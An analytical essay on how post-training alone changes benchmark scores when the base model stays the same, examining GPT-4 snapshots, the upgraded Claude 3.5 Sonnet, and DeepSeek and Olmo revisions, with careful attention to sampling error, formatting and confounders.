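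Small failures also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake makes it fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of such tasks, compared with only 12% for a model that is right 90% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but a modest improvement in reliability can still raise the success rate a lot.

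Exam-like questions from GPQA Diamond carried 20% of the weight in METR's suite. If METR kept the four answer options, an agent that guessed at random on these questions and failed every other task would average 5%, the same as the base model. The base model averaged 73.7% on OpenAI's exams, so it probably knew more than its METR score suggests but failed to turn that knowledge into usable actions, at least with the prompt METR gave it.

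Informal evidence supports this. In the LessWrong post *impressions from base gpt 4*, another outsider with access to the base model wrote that it was far more intelligent than the GPT-3.5 base, and that all four continuations it generated from a prompt were often technically correct and insightful. This user chose among the continuations by hand, and so supplied some of the direction that an agent has to provide for itself.

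Together, the two studies suggest that post-training made a large difference to GPT-4's performance as an agent but very little to its performance on well-prompted exams. This fits the view that post-training mainly brings out abilities the base already has, although neither study tested whether a better prompt could have closed METR's gap. In same-base comparisons, the measured effect of post-training can be close to zero or as large as the difference between model generations, depending on how much the test requires beyond knowing the answer.

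### The March and June 2023 snapshots

METR treated gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613 as the results of successive rounds of post-training on the same base model. Many users thought the second round had made GPT-4 worse. A July 2023 study seemed to confirm this, finding that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Those two figures come from the first version of the study, and they are still the best known. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, revised both the tests and the results later that year. Their version of 31 October 2023 gives these results for GPT-4:

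| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers, asked to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers, without that request | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code accepted exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Code accepted after removal of other text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Questions needing several facts, answered through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
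| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

The prime-number result changed because of, or at least in line with, an objection from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They ran the snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction, which explains why its score on the original test rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

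Narayanan and Kapoor also read the March version's working. In one reply, it listed every prime it would need to try as a divisor of 19997, then, without doing any division, answered that none of them divided the number. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and were guessing, with different default guesses.

That conclusion is slightly too strong for the March version. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The June version's 51.1% is close to that, but the March version scored 84.0%. The results probably differ because of which composites were tested. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. This left only about one in twenty of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The March version may well have recognised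 many of the easier composites they excluded.

Even so, the decline looks like a change in how the model responded to the prompt. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to think step by step. The March version did so, averaging 821 characters per reply in the original test, while the June version usually replied just "No" and averaged fewer than four characters. The happy-number results separate the effect of this request from the models' performance without it. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1.) Without the request, the June version did slightly better than the March version. With it, the March version gained 56.6 points and the June version only 3.2, so the June version had lost most of the benefit of that particular prompt.

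The code results have an even simpler explanation, which is formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, submitted each reply to the site, and counted how many its automatic judge accepted. They had told the models to produce only code, but the June version wrapped its code in the marks that chat programs use to display a code block, and the judge rejected it. When the team kept only the code, the June version's score rose from 10% to 70%, 18 points above the March version's. With only 50 problems, the standard error of that difference is nearly 10 points if the errors are independent, so the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the data don't support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

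Formatting could also lower the March version's score. On questions that needed several facts, the models searched Wikipedia through an agent from LangChain, a popular software framework that required each reply in a fixed format. In the example that Chen and colleagues show, the March version found the right answer but did not use the format, and the agent returned an error message. They suggest this sensitivity to format as one explanation for the rise from 1.2% to 37.8%. A similar problem is the most likely explanation for the raw base's poor performance in METR's scaffold, but the March version had already been through post-training.

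Chen and colleagues interpret most of the declines as worse instruction following. On a separate set of instructions, the share of replies that put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets as requested fell from 99.5% for the March version to 0.5% for the June version. The June version did use the brackets, but it capitalised the word inside them, which the strict test counted as a failure. More significantly, when asked not to apologise or call itself an AI model, the March version complied 74% of the time and the June version 19%. The June version also did worse when given two instructions at once. Its accuracy at removing quotation marks while adding a comma to each word was 24 points lower, though it handled single formatting instructions about as well as the March version.

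Some of the June version's reluctance to answer was probably deliberate. It directly answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21%. With a well-known jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. The same caution may explain why it declined to answer most of the opinion survey. These refusals would lower its score on a helpfulness benchmark but raise it on a safety benchmark.

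In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that GPT-4's capability had degraded, but that some prompts now produced different behaviour and users needed slightly different ones to get the old results. But nobody had shown that every ability survived the update, and the fall of about 4 points on the medical questions is hard to attribute to formatting alone. On those questions, 12.2% of the June version's answers differed from the March version's, so the update had corrected some errors while introducing others.

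The distinction was little help to people who had built software on GPT-4. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra describes how developers come to trust a certain behaviour, then find their application misbehaving after an unannounced change.

Arena's visitors also seemed to prefer the older version. When LMSYS first rated the two snapshots separately, in December 2023, gpt-4-0314 scored 1201 and gpt-4-0613 scored 1152. That 49-point gap implies voters would choose the March version about 57% of the time. LMSYS offered two other explanations for the gap. Arena had replaced the March version at the end of June, so its votes came from an earlier period, when visitors may have asked different questions or judged answers differently. It had also never been compared with models added later. To check, LMSYS brought the March version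 back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well. The preference was therefore probably real, although LMSYS did not report a final result from direct contests between the two.

The March version did better with voters, while the June version did better in LangChain's agent and, once the formatting was removed, at least as well on code. A single score for each snapshot would have hidden this. The code results show most clearly how much a same-base comparison can depend on the scoring method. For the same replies from the same two models, the estimated effect of the update was −42 points with a few formatting marks left in and +18 points with them removed.

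### The GPT-4 Turbo snapshots

OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo in its product line over the following months. It announced the model in November 2023 as the next generation of GPT-4, with knowledge up to April 2023. Nearly all of the original GPT-4's pretraining data cut off in September 2021. The gap of more than a year and a half supports METR's decision to leave GPT-4 Turbo out of its study.

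Comparisons among the GPT-4 Turbo snapshots are more promising. OpenAI tested three of them with the same short system prompt, and asked each to reason before answering, mostly without solved examples. Its table also covers MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic:

| Snapshot | GPQA | MATH | MMLU | HumanEval | MGSM | DROP |
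|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (gpt-4-1106-preview) | 42.5 | 64.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 83.2 |
| January 2024 (gpt-4-0125-preview) | 41.4 | 64.5 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 81.5 |
| April 2024 (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09) | 49.3 | 73.4 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.6 | 86.0 |

Scores changed little between November and January. GPQA fell by 1.1 points and MATH rose by 0.2, both well within sampling error. The 2.9-point gain on HumanEval amounts to about five of its 164 problems. In April, every score rose, with the largest gains on MATH (8.9 points) and GPQA (7.9 points).

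The gain on MATH is statistically significant. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points on the full set of 5,000 problems and about 1.3 on half of them. The gain on GPQA is less certain. If OpenAI asked each of the 198 Diamond questions once and the errors are independent, a gain would have to be nearly 10 points to be significant, and this one was 7.9. Scores rose on all six tests, which is some further evidence of a general improvement.

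If the three snapshots share a base, a change in post-training raised the MATH score by nearly nine points in about three months. The April snapshot would then show that post-training can clearly affect scores of this kind, which the exam comparison might not have led a reader to expect. One important difference is that OpenAI's exam prompts gave the base worked explanations to imitate, while on MATH the model had to produce its own reasoning, which training can improve. METR's raw-base study can't be used to predict the size of such a gain, because it measured the whole difference between base and assistant, on different tasks.

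The shared base is only a presumption, however, drawn mainly from the common name and the short time between releases. The scores would look much the same if OpenAI had added a round of mid-training on mathematics and science before the April release. Measuring the width of each snapshot's network, as Finlayson and colleagues did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, could at least have revealed a switch to a base of a different size.

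That check now depends on previously saved outputs. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, and its *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-turbo. Even before these shutdowns, when Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, it could not obtain the March 2023 release's scores on GPQA Diamond or the hardest MATH problems, so it used the June snapshot instead.

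## The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and an upgraded version on 22 October. The upgrade kept the same name, speed and price ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens). Only the dates in their API names distinguished the two versions. Scores rose without any announced change of base model, as with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude, there are also results on long tasks with tools, and several outside groups tested both versions.

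### Anthropic's own scores

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), stressed gains in coding and tool use. The table combines these with smaller changes from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. The last column shows each gain as a share of the June version's failures. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the June version failed 66.6% of tasks and the October version failed 51.0%, so the upgrade removed 23% of the failures.

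| Test | June | October | Change (points) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.4% | 49.0% | +15.6 | 23% |
| Anthropic's internal agentic coding test | 64% | 78% | +14 | 39% |
| TAU-bench, airline | 36.0% | 46.0% | +10.0 | 16% |
| TAU-bench, retail | 62.6% | 69.2% | +6.6 | 18% |
| MATH | 71.1% | 78.3% | +7.2 | 25% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6% | 16.0% | +6.4 | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.4% | 65.0% | +5.6 | 14% |
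| MMLU-Pro | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 | 12% |
| HumanEval | 92.0% | 93.7% | +1.7 | 21% |
| MMLU (no solved examples) | 88.3% | 89.3% | +1.0 | 9% |

The tasks with tools gained the most percentage points. Measured by the share of failures removed, MATH improved slightly more than SWE-bench Verified, and HumanEval came close, although its gain was only about three problems. So the gains in points differ partly because some tests left more room for improvement than others. The two MMLU tests, which depend most on knowledge, are near the bottom on both measures.

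The SWE-bench gain is about five times its standard error of 3.1 points, so chance can't explain it. The TAU-bench gains are less certain because the airline part has only 50 cases and the retail part 115. With one attempt per case, the standard errors of the differences would be about 10 points for airline and 6 for retail, roughly as large as the gains. Anthropic made at least eight attempts per case, which reduces the noise but does not make up for the small number of cases. On GPQA Diamond, the gain of 5.6 points is only slightly larger than its standard error.

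The June scores for GPQA, MATH, MMLU and HumanEval are identical to those Anthropic published at the original launch. Anthropic probably reused them, since a fresh run would have produced slightly different numbers. If so, the measured gain includes the effect of any changes to its testing code between June and October.

Anthropic also asked people to chat with both versions. The raters preferred the October version 61% of the time for work with documents and 58% for creative writing, but only 52% for coding. On Arena's scale, 52% corresponds to a lead of about 14 points. The coding preference could be so slight because a rater who reads a few replies may not notice an advantage that builds up over dozens of steps.

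### How Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified

For each task, the model receives a description of the issue and a copy of the project's code from just before the developers fixed it. The model decides when to submit. The benchmark then runs hidden tests that accompanied the developers' fix.

Anthropic built a simple scaffold on the code of the SWE-agent framework. It consists of a prompt, which suggests an approach, and two tools, one for running Bash commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model chooses its own steps and continues until it submits or fills its 200,000-token context. In one successful run, it looked through the project, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the code and ran the script again. That run took 12 steps, while others took more than 100.

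Much of the work went into preventing mistakes with the tools. Models sometimes got relative file paths wrong after leaving the project's main folder, so Anthropic made the editing tool require absolute paths. The model changes a file by giving the exact text to replace, and the tool makes the edit only if that text occurs exactly once. Otherwise it returns an error message so the model can try again.

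Better tools of this kind can raise a score without any change to the model. In the caption to its chart, Anthropic describes the Claude scores as "all using this agent scaffold", so the new model and its predecessor were not tested with different scaffolds. But Anthropic also says the scaffold was optimised for the October version. The June version might have scored higher with prompts and tools tuned for it, so some of the 15.6-point difference may come from the tuning.

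### Time horizons

METR has measured both versions on its own tasks, most of which it keeps private. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first times skilled people on each task, then runs the model about eight times on the same task. It fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

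*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported time horizons of 18.2 minutes for the June version and 29.0 minutes for the October version, a rise of 59%, using the same scaffold for both. METR later revised its tasks and testing software (*Time Horizon 1.1*), and its estimates for older models generally fell. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* lists 11.4 and 20.5 minutes, evidently from METR's later estimates, a rise of 80%. Comparing the original June estimate with the later October estimate would misleadingly show a rise of only 13%.

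According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence intervals for individual horizons often extend by a factor of two in both directions. For the first edition, that would mean roughly 9 to 36 minutes for the June version and 14 to 58 for the October version. The ratio between the two horizons should be more reliable than this overlap suggests, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts both estimates in the same direction.

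Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, horizons would rise by about 50% in four months. The gain from the Sonnet upgrade therefore roughly matched the long-run trend, even though that trend includes models built on new and larger bases.

In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR described testing the June and October versions on a set of machine-learning research tasks. The two performed much alike unless METR split the eight-hour budget into 30-minute attempts and kept the best result, which helped the October version more. This method is realistic only where a user can restart the work and tell which result is best.

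### The joint government test

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, examined the October version before its release. They compared it with the June version, using agents they had tuned for both (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both models received the same number of attempts and messages, so the comparison is fairer than one using a scaffold built for the newer model.

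| Test | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| UK: software engineering | 64% | 66% |
| UK: general reasoning with tools | 29% | 47% |
| UK: easier cybersecurity tasks, best of ten attempts | 82% | 90% |
| UK: harder cybersecurity tasks, best of ten attempts | 29% | 36% |
| US: MLAgentBench (improving machine-learning models) | 46% | 57% |
| US: Cybench (hacking competitions), average attempt | 25.3% | 26.5% |

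A single task held the UK institute's measured gain in software engineering to two points, despite the jump on SWE-bench Verified. The institute averaged six groups of tasks equally, and one group consisted only of this task, on which success fell from 50% to 20%. Without that group, the averages would be about 66% and 75%, a gain of nine points. The task was to build a fake version of Anthropic's API that steals users' access keys, so refusals may have contributed to the fall. Chance may also have contributed.

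The 18-point gain in general reasoning is similarly fragile. About three-quarters of it came from two of the six task groups, which together contained 11 tasks. One group involved working out whether activities were profitable, and the other involved finding information in local documents. On GAIA, a larger set of questions that involve web browsing, the gains ranged from 3 to 11 points depending on difficulty.

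None of the US results shows a clear improvement. MLAgentBench had nine tasks, and the 11-point gain is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 9 points. Cybench could show little difference because all four models in the comparison failed the same 25 of its 40 tasks in all ten attempts, and the June version already solved another seven every time. On the harder UK cybersecurity tasks, the gain from 29% to 36% is one extra task out of 14.

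Epoch AI also lists results from tests without tools. On GPQA Diamond, it lists 54% for the June version and 55% for the October version, a much smaller gain than Anthropic reported, though sampling error could explain the difference. The score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 52% to 57%. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions designed to trip models up, the score rose from 28% to 41%, so large gains were evidently possible without tools or long chains of actions.

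### Evidence for a shared base

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a base. Anthropic kept the name, price and speed, and its addendum lists a knowledge cutoff of April 2024 for both. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model announced the same day as the upgrade, has a cutoff of July 2024, so Anthropic had newer data but apparently did not use it to update Sonnet.

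Dario Amodei's public remarks leave it unclear whether the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the original's base. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, recorded soon after the upgrade, Fridman asked why the new Sonnet was so much better at programming. Amodei replied that the progress had been across the board: "It's in the pre-training, it's in the post-training". Taken at face value, this means that the base changed too. However, he had just praised the original version as well, and may have been describing Anthropic's progress in general.

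Later in the interview, he explained that model names are hard to choose because a company may find it can fairly quickly make a better pretrained model with the same size and shape as the previous one. Such a model could run at the same speed and sell at the same price, so speed and price are weak evidence of whether Anthropic had replaced Sonnet's base.

His better-known remark, which credits post-training with most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7, comes from a discussion of Claude 3.7 on the Hard Fork podcast in early 2025. As Interconnects quotes him, he contrasted these models with a bigger base model that Anthropic would soon release. He was in a position to know, so this is good evidence that post-training produced most of the improvement. But other changes may have contributed too, and he didn't say how much of each upgrade came from post-training. The base model could also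 have changed without getting bigger.

The two remarks are compatible if Anthropic gave the June base some more training, or replaced it with a slightly better one of the same size, and then made larger changes in post-training. They are also compatible if the base was unchanged and the first remark was imprecise. If "most" applied to SWE-bench Verified, post-training would account for between 7.8 and 15.6 points of the gain. Amodei wasn't discussing any one benchmark, though, so this range is only an illustration.

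### Why tasks with many steps improved more

As with GPT-4 in METR's study, small improvements in reliability may add up over many steps. Suppose every SWE-bench task took 12 steps, like Anthropic's example, and any mistake caused the task to fail. Raising the score from 33.4% to 49.0% would then require raising the accuracy of each step from 91.3% to 94.2%, or about three points. This calculation is only an illustration, since Claude can often recover from its mistakes.

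Better recovery from mistakes is probably part of the explanation. Anthropic's staff read through the SWE-bench runs and noticed that the October version corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions where those models had kept repeating the same mistake. The UK institute observed something similar on a task of removing duplicates from a large dataset. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which the October version repeatedly failed to patch a file, then succeeded by rewriting the whole file. This evidence is informal and comes from selected runs, and none of the three groups calculated how much of the gain came from better recovery. A greater variety of attempts might also explain why keeping the best of several helped the October version more in METR's research tasks, but that is conjecture.

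Claude 3.5 Haiku was a better software agent than the June Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 40.6% to the June Sonnet's 33.4%, despite much weaker scientific knowledge and reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, it scored only 41.6%, while the June Sonnet scored 59.4%. Haiku also did worse on both parts of TAU-bench, so it had no general advantage in using tools. Most likely, Anthropic had developed better training for agentic coding, perhaps reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic tests, and applied it to both October models. The scores fit this explanation but do not identify the method, and Haiku's newer base may also have helped.

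Anthropic trained the October version for at least one new kind of multi-step work, operating a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of this ability, or 22% when Anthropic allowed more steps and adjusted the prompt. Practice at acting, checking the result and trying again might carry over to software engineering, but nobody outside Anthropic can test this without a version trained on only computer use or only software engineering.

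The small changes on MMLU are consistent with the idea that post-training adds little factual knowledge. But Anthropic could also have got similar scores by training a new base model on much the same data, so we can't tell from them whether the two versions shared a base model.

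## Open-weight revisions whose base is known

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained network and often name the base it came from. This makes same-base comparisons more reliable than they are for GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic never published. Outsiders had to infer from names, dates and executives' remarks that revisions of those models shared a base.

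### The models and their bases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3, a general assistant whose base it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. It then revised both models, releasing V3-0324 in March and R1-0528 in May.

V3-0324 uses the same base as V3, according to the Chinese technology blog 苏米客, which repeats DeepSeek's announcement. According to the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope, R1-0528 has the same base as R1, and DeepSeek improved only the post-training. Zhitong Finance's *Deepseek-R1-0528 Update Official Detailed Explanation* (2025) and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* both identify that base as the V3 base of December 2024.

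All four models therefore share one base, and different post-training has produced GPQA Diamond scores that span almost 22 points: 59.1% for V3, 68.4% for V3-0324, 71.5% for R1 and 81.0% for R1-0528.

Parameter counts can make a shared base look like two. NVIDIA lists 671 billion parameters for R1-0528, while ModelScope lists 685 billion because it also counts the 14 billion in an extra layer for predicting several tokens at once. A company can add such a layer to speed up a model without replacing the base.

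The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has revised two of its fully documented models, OLMoE Instruct and Olmo 3 Think.

More recently, DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Flash in April 2026 and the official version, V4-Flash-0731, at the end of July. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reports that, according to DeepSeek, the architecture had not changed and the gains came entirely from post-training. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) says the model has the same structure and size but calls it "retrained". DeepSeek's claim that all the gains came from post-training implies that the two versions share a base, unless it counts mid-training as post-training. The unchanged architecture alone would not establish that.

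The evidence is weaker for V4-Pro, the larger model in the family. According to the newsletter article *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, V4-Pro-0813, released in August, has the same architecture and parameter count as the preview, but DeepSeek did not specify what it had changed.

The scores below come from the developers, except for some of the V4-Flash results, which come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with automatic tests, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU. Terminal-Bench tests agents on technical work, DeepSWE on software engineering, and CyberGym on finding software vulnerabilities. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall.

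| Revision | Test | Before | After | Known confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 → V3-0324 | MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 81.2 | Methods, and perhaps data, from R1 |
| | GPQA | 59.1 | 68.4 | Same |
| | AIME | 39.6 | 59.4 | Same, and few questions |
| | LiveCodeBench | 39.2 | 49.2 | Same as for MMLU-Pro |
| R1 → R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 87.5 | Answers almost twice as long; questions public before the revision |
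| | GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 81.0 | Probably longer answers |
| | LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 73.3 | Probably longer answers |
| | MMLU-Pro | 84.0 | 85.0 | Probably longer answers |
| | MMLU-Redux | 92.9 | 93.4 | Little room for improvement |
| | SimpleQA | 30.1 | 27.8 | Possibly less guessing |
| R1-0528 → V3.1 (thinking mode) | Overall answer quality | No figure | "Comparable" | About 840 billion tokens of further pretraining |
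| OLMoE Instruct, first → second version | Average of several tests | 35 | 48 | New mid-training on 100 billion tokens |
| Olmo 3 Think → Olmo 3.1 Think | AIME | No figure | Over 5 points higher | Ai2 chose its best run to extend |
| | IFBench | No figure | Over 20 points higher | Same |
| V4-Flash preview → 0731 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek's run | 61.8 | 82.7 | DeepSeek's own scaffold |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1, independent run | 62 | 79 | Possible mid-training |
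| | DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | DeepSeek's own scaffold |
| | CyberGym | 38.7 | 76.7 | DeepSeek's own scaffold |
| | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | Little room for improvement |
| | AA-Omniscience, share correct | 37 | 37 | Possible mid-training |
| V4-Pro preview → 0813 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.1 | 87.9 | Undisclosed changes; DeepSeek's own scaffold |
| | DeepSWE | 12.8 | 62.7 | Same |

### Large gains in reasoning, little change in recall

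R1-0528 improved most on problems that a model can solve by reasoning from information it has already learned. It gained 17.5 points on AIME 2025 and 9.5 on GPQA Diamond. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports a gain of 9.8 points on LiveCodeBench. The model gained only half a point on MMLU-Redux and lost 2.3 points on SimpleQA.

The revision reduced R1's failures by 58% on AIME and 33% on GPQA Diamond, but by only 7% on MMLU-Redux and 6% on MMLU-Pro. A lack of room for improvement does not explain this pattern. R1's score of 92.9 on MMLU-Redux did limit the possible gain there, but SimpleQA had the most room of all these tests, and its score fell.

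Chance probably doesn't explain the fall either. If DeepSeek used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the standard error of the difference is about one point. But R1-0528 may not have lost any knowledge. DeepSeek says it hallucinates less than R1, and a model that declines to answer when it is unsure makes fewer errors but also misses some questions it would have guessed correctly. DeepSeek's table lists only the share of correct answers, so it doesn't show whether R1-0528 declined more often.

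The difference between reasoning and recall may arise because reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model produces at least occasionally. A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by trying several approaches and checking each one, but checking cannot supply an obscure date that the model never learned.

V3-0324 is weaker evidence for the pattern because none of its four published tests measures recall alone. Its AIME score rose the most, by 19.8 points, and its MMLU-Pro score the least, by 5.3. But the revision eliminated similar shares of V3's errors on MMLU-Pro (22%) and GPQA (23%). MMLU-Pro tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and V3 probably had more to gain from better reasoning than R1, whose revision added only one point there.

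AIME results are less precise than they look, since each year's competition has just 30 problems. R1-0528's gain is about five problems. With one attempt per problem and independent errors, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* reproduces DeepSeek's test settings, which include 16 answers per question, so the actual standard error is smaller. The gains on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench also make it unlikely that the AIME improvement is noise.

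Contamination is harder to rule out for AIME 2025. The competition took place in February 2025, between DeepSeek's releases of R1 and R1-0528, so leaked questions could have helped only the revision. There is no specific evidence that they did. GPQA's questions were public well before either release, and R1-0528 gained 9.5 points on that benchmark too.

### Longer answers

R1-0528 used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000, according to DeepSeek. The model activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and each takes about two arithmetic operations, which makes about 74 billion operations per token, ignoring the extra computation that longer text requires. An average answer therefore took about 1.7 quadrillion operations, up from 0.9 quadrillion. A model can use the extra tokens to try another method, check a step or start again.

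The increase in token use was smaller across a wider range of tests. The Decoder reports that R1-0528 used 99 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's evaluations, 40% more than R1's 71 million.

R1-0528's longer answers are part of the effect of post-training. DeepSeek set the same maximum of 64,000 tokens for all its models, and R1-0528 had learned to use more of it.

Even so, making the old R1 reason for longer might have produced part of the gain. R1-0528's gain on GPQA Diamond is almost exactly the same size as the gap between o3-mini's low and high reasoning settings on GPQA. Extra reasoning can evidently produce a gain of that size, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not prove that longer reasoning produced R1-0528's gain.

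A tester could separate the effects by running both versions with several token budgets and plotting each version's score against the tokens it used. If the curves coincided, R1-0528's higher scores would come only from using more tokens. If R1-0528's curve were higher, the revision would also have improved the model's reasoning at a given length.

A revision can score higher without writing longer answers. V4-Flash-0731 scored 10 points higher than its preview on Artificial Analysis's overall index while using 12% fewer output tokens (206 million, down from 234 million). That total covers many kinds of task, so the model may still have written more on some.

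### What V3-0324 took from R1

V3-0324 remained a general assistant, and DeepSeek (2025) recommended it for tasks that do not need complex reasoning. But 苏米客 reports that DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning techniques developed for R1. This may explain why it closed three-quarters of the gap between V3 and R1 on GPQA and about two-thirds on MMLU-Pro.

DeepSeek may have borrowed data as well. In its model card for V3-0324, DeepSeek says it aligned the model's Chinese writing with R1's style. It could have done this by training V3-0324 on text written by R1 or by rewarding answers that resembled R1's. The sources that describe the borrowed methods do not show which approach it used.

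R1 shares V3's base, so the usual objection to distillation, that the student benefits from its teacher's pretraining, does not apply here. If V3-0324 learned from R1's answers, its gain still came from post-training that base, but DeepSeek did some of that post-training while making R1. The cost of V3-0324's improvement would then include part of the cost of R1.

The more common problem is that one revision has learned from a model with a different base. DeepSeek trained the base of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on R1-0528's reasoning, and ModelScope reports that the resulting model came second only to R1-0528 on the 2024 AIME. Comparing this model with Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3-8B would hold the base fixed, but the difference would still depend partly on the pretraining of R1-0528, which has more than 80 times as many parameters.

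V3-0324's test conditions are also uncertain. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* repeats DeepSeek's scores but notes that DeepSeek had not supplied its benchmarking method. If DeepSeek changed the prompts or the answer limit between versions, some of the gain could come from those changes.

### Extra pretraining in V3.1 and OLMoE

DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, complicates a same-base comparison because DeepSeek continued V3's pretraining to help the model handle longer documents. This added 840 billion tokens, about 6% as many as in the original pretraining. According to the V3.1 model card, the added training used 630 billion tokens with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and 209 billion with inputs of up to 128,000. These are 10 and 3.3 times the amounts in V3's long-document training, which implies that V3 used about 63 billion tokens in each phase.

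V3.1 combines a thinking and a non-thinking mode in one model. DeepSeek says the thinking mode gives answers comparable in quality to R1-0528's but responds faster, and it attributes improvements in tool use to post-training. Post-training plausibly did improve tool use, but the extra pretraining could also have helped, for instance by making the model better at following a long series of actions. A difference in performance between V3.1 and either of the earlier models would reflect both the extra pretraining and the changes in post-training.

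DeepSeek also changed the tokenizer's configuration for V3.1. It had already done so for R1-0528, in connection with tool calls, without changing the base. A small configuration change is therefore much weaker evidence of a new base than a new vocabulary would be.

The second version of OLMoE Instruct raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. FriendliAI's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0125*, a copy of Ai2's documentation, shows that Ai2 took a checkpoint from 5,033 billion tokens into pretraining and trained it on another 100 billion. That final stage was about 2% of the total, but developers choose mid-training data for its effect on particular skills, so its influence could be much larger than its share of the tokens.

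Ai2 then applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, as Ai2's *OLMoE-1B-7B-0125-Instruct* documents. Call the two bases B₁ and B₂ and the two post-training recipes P₁ and P₂. With the test conditions held fixed, the total gain splits into two parts:

S(B₂, P₂) − S(B₁, P₁) = [S(B₂, P₂) − S(B₁, P₂)] + [S(B₁, P₂) − S(B₁, P₁)]

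The left bracket measures the effect of the new base, and the right bracket measures the effect of the new post-training. Together they total 13 points. Finding the split requires applying the new recipe to the old base and measuring S(B₁, P₂). Ai2's *OLMoE January 2025* (2025) shows that the training data for each stage are public, so an outside group with enough computing power could run this experiment. It could also apply the old recipe to the new base, but that might split the 13 points differently, because a recipe can work better on one base than on another.

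### A longer run of the same training

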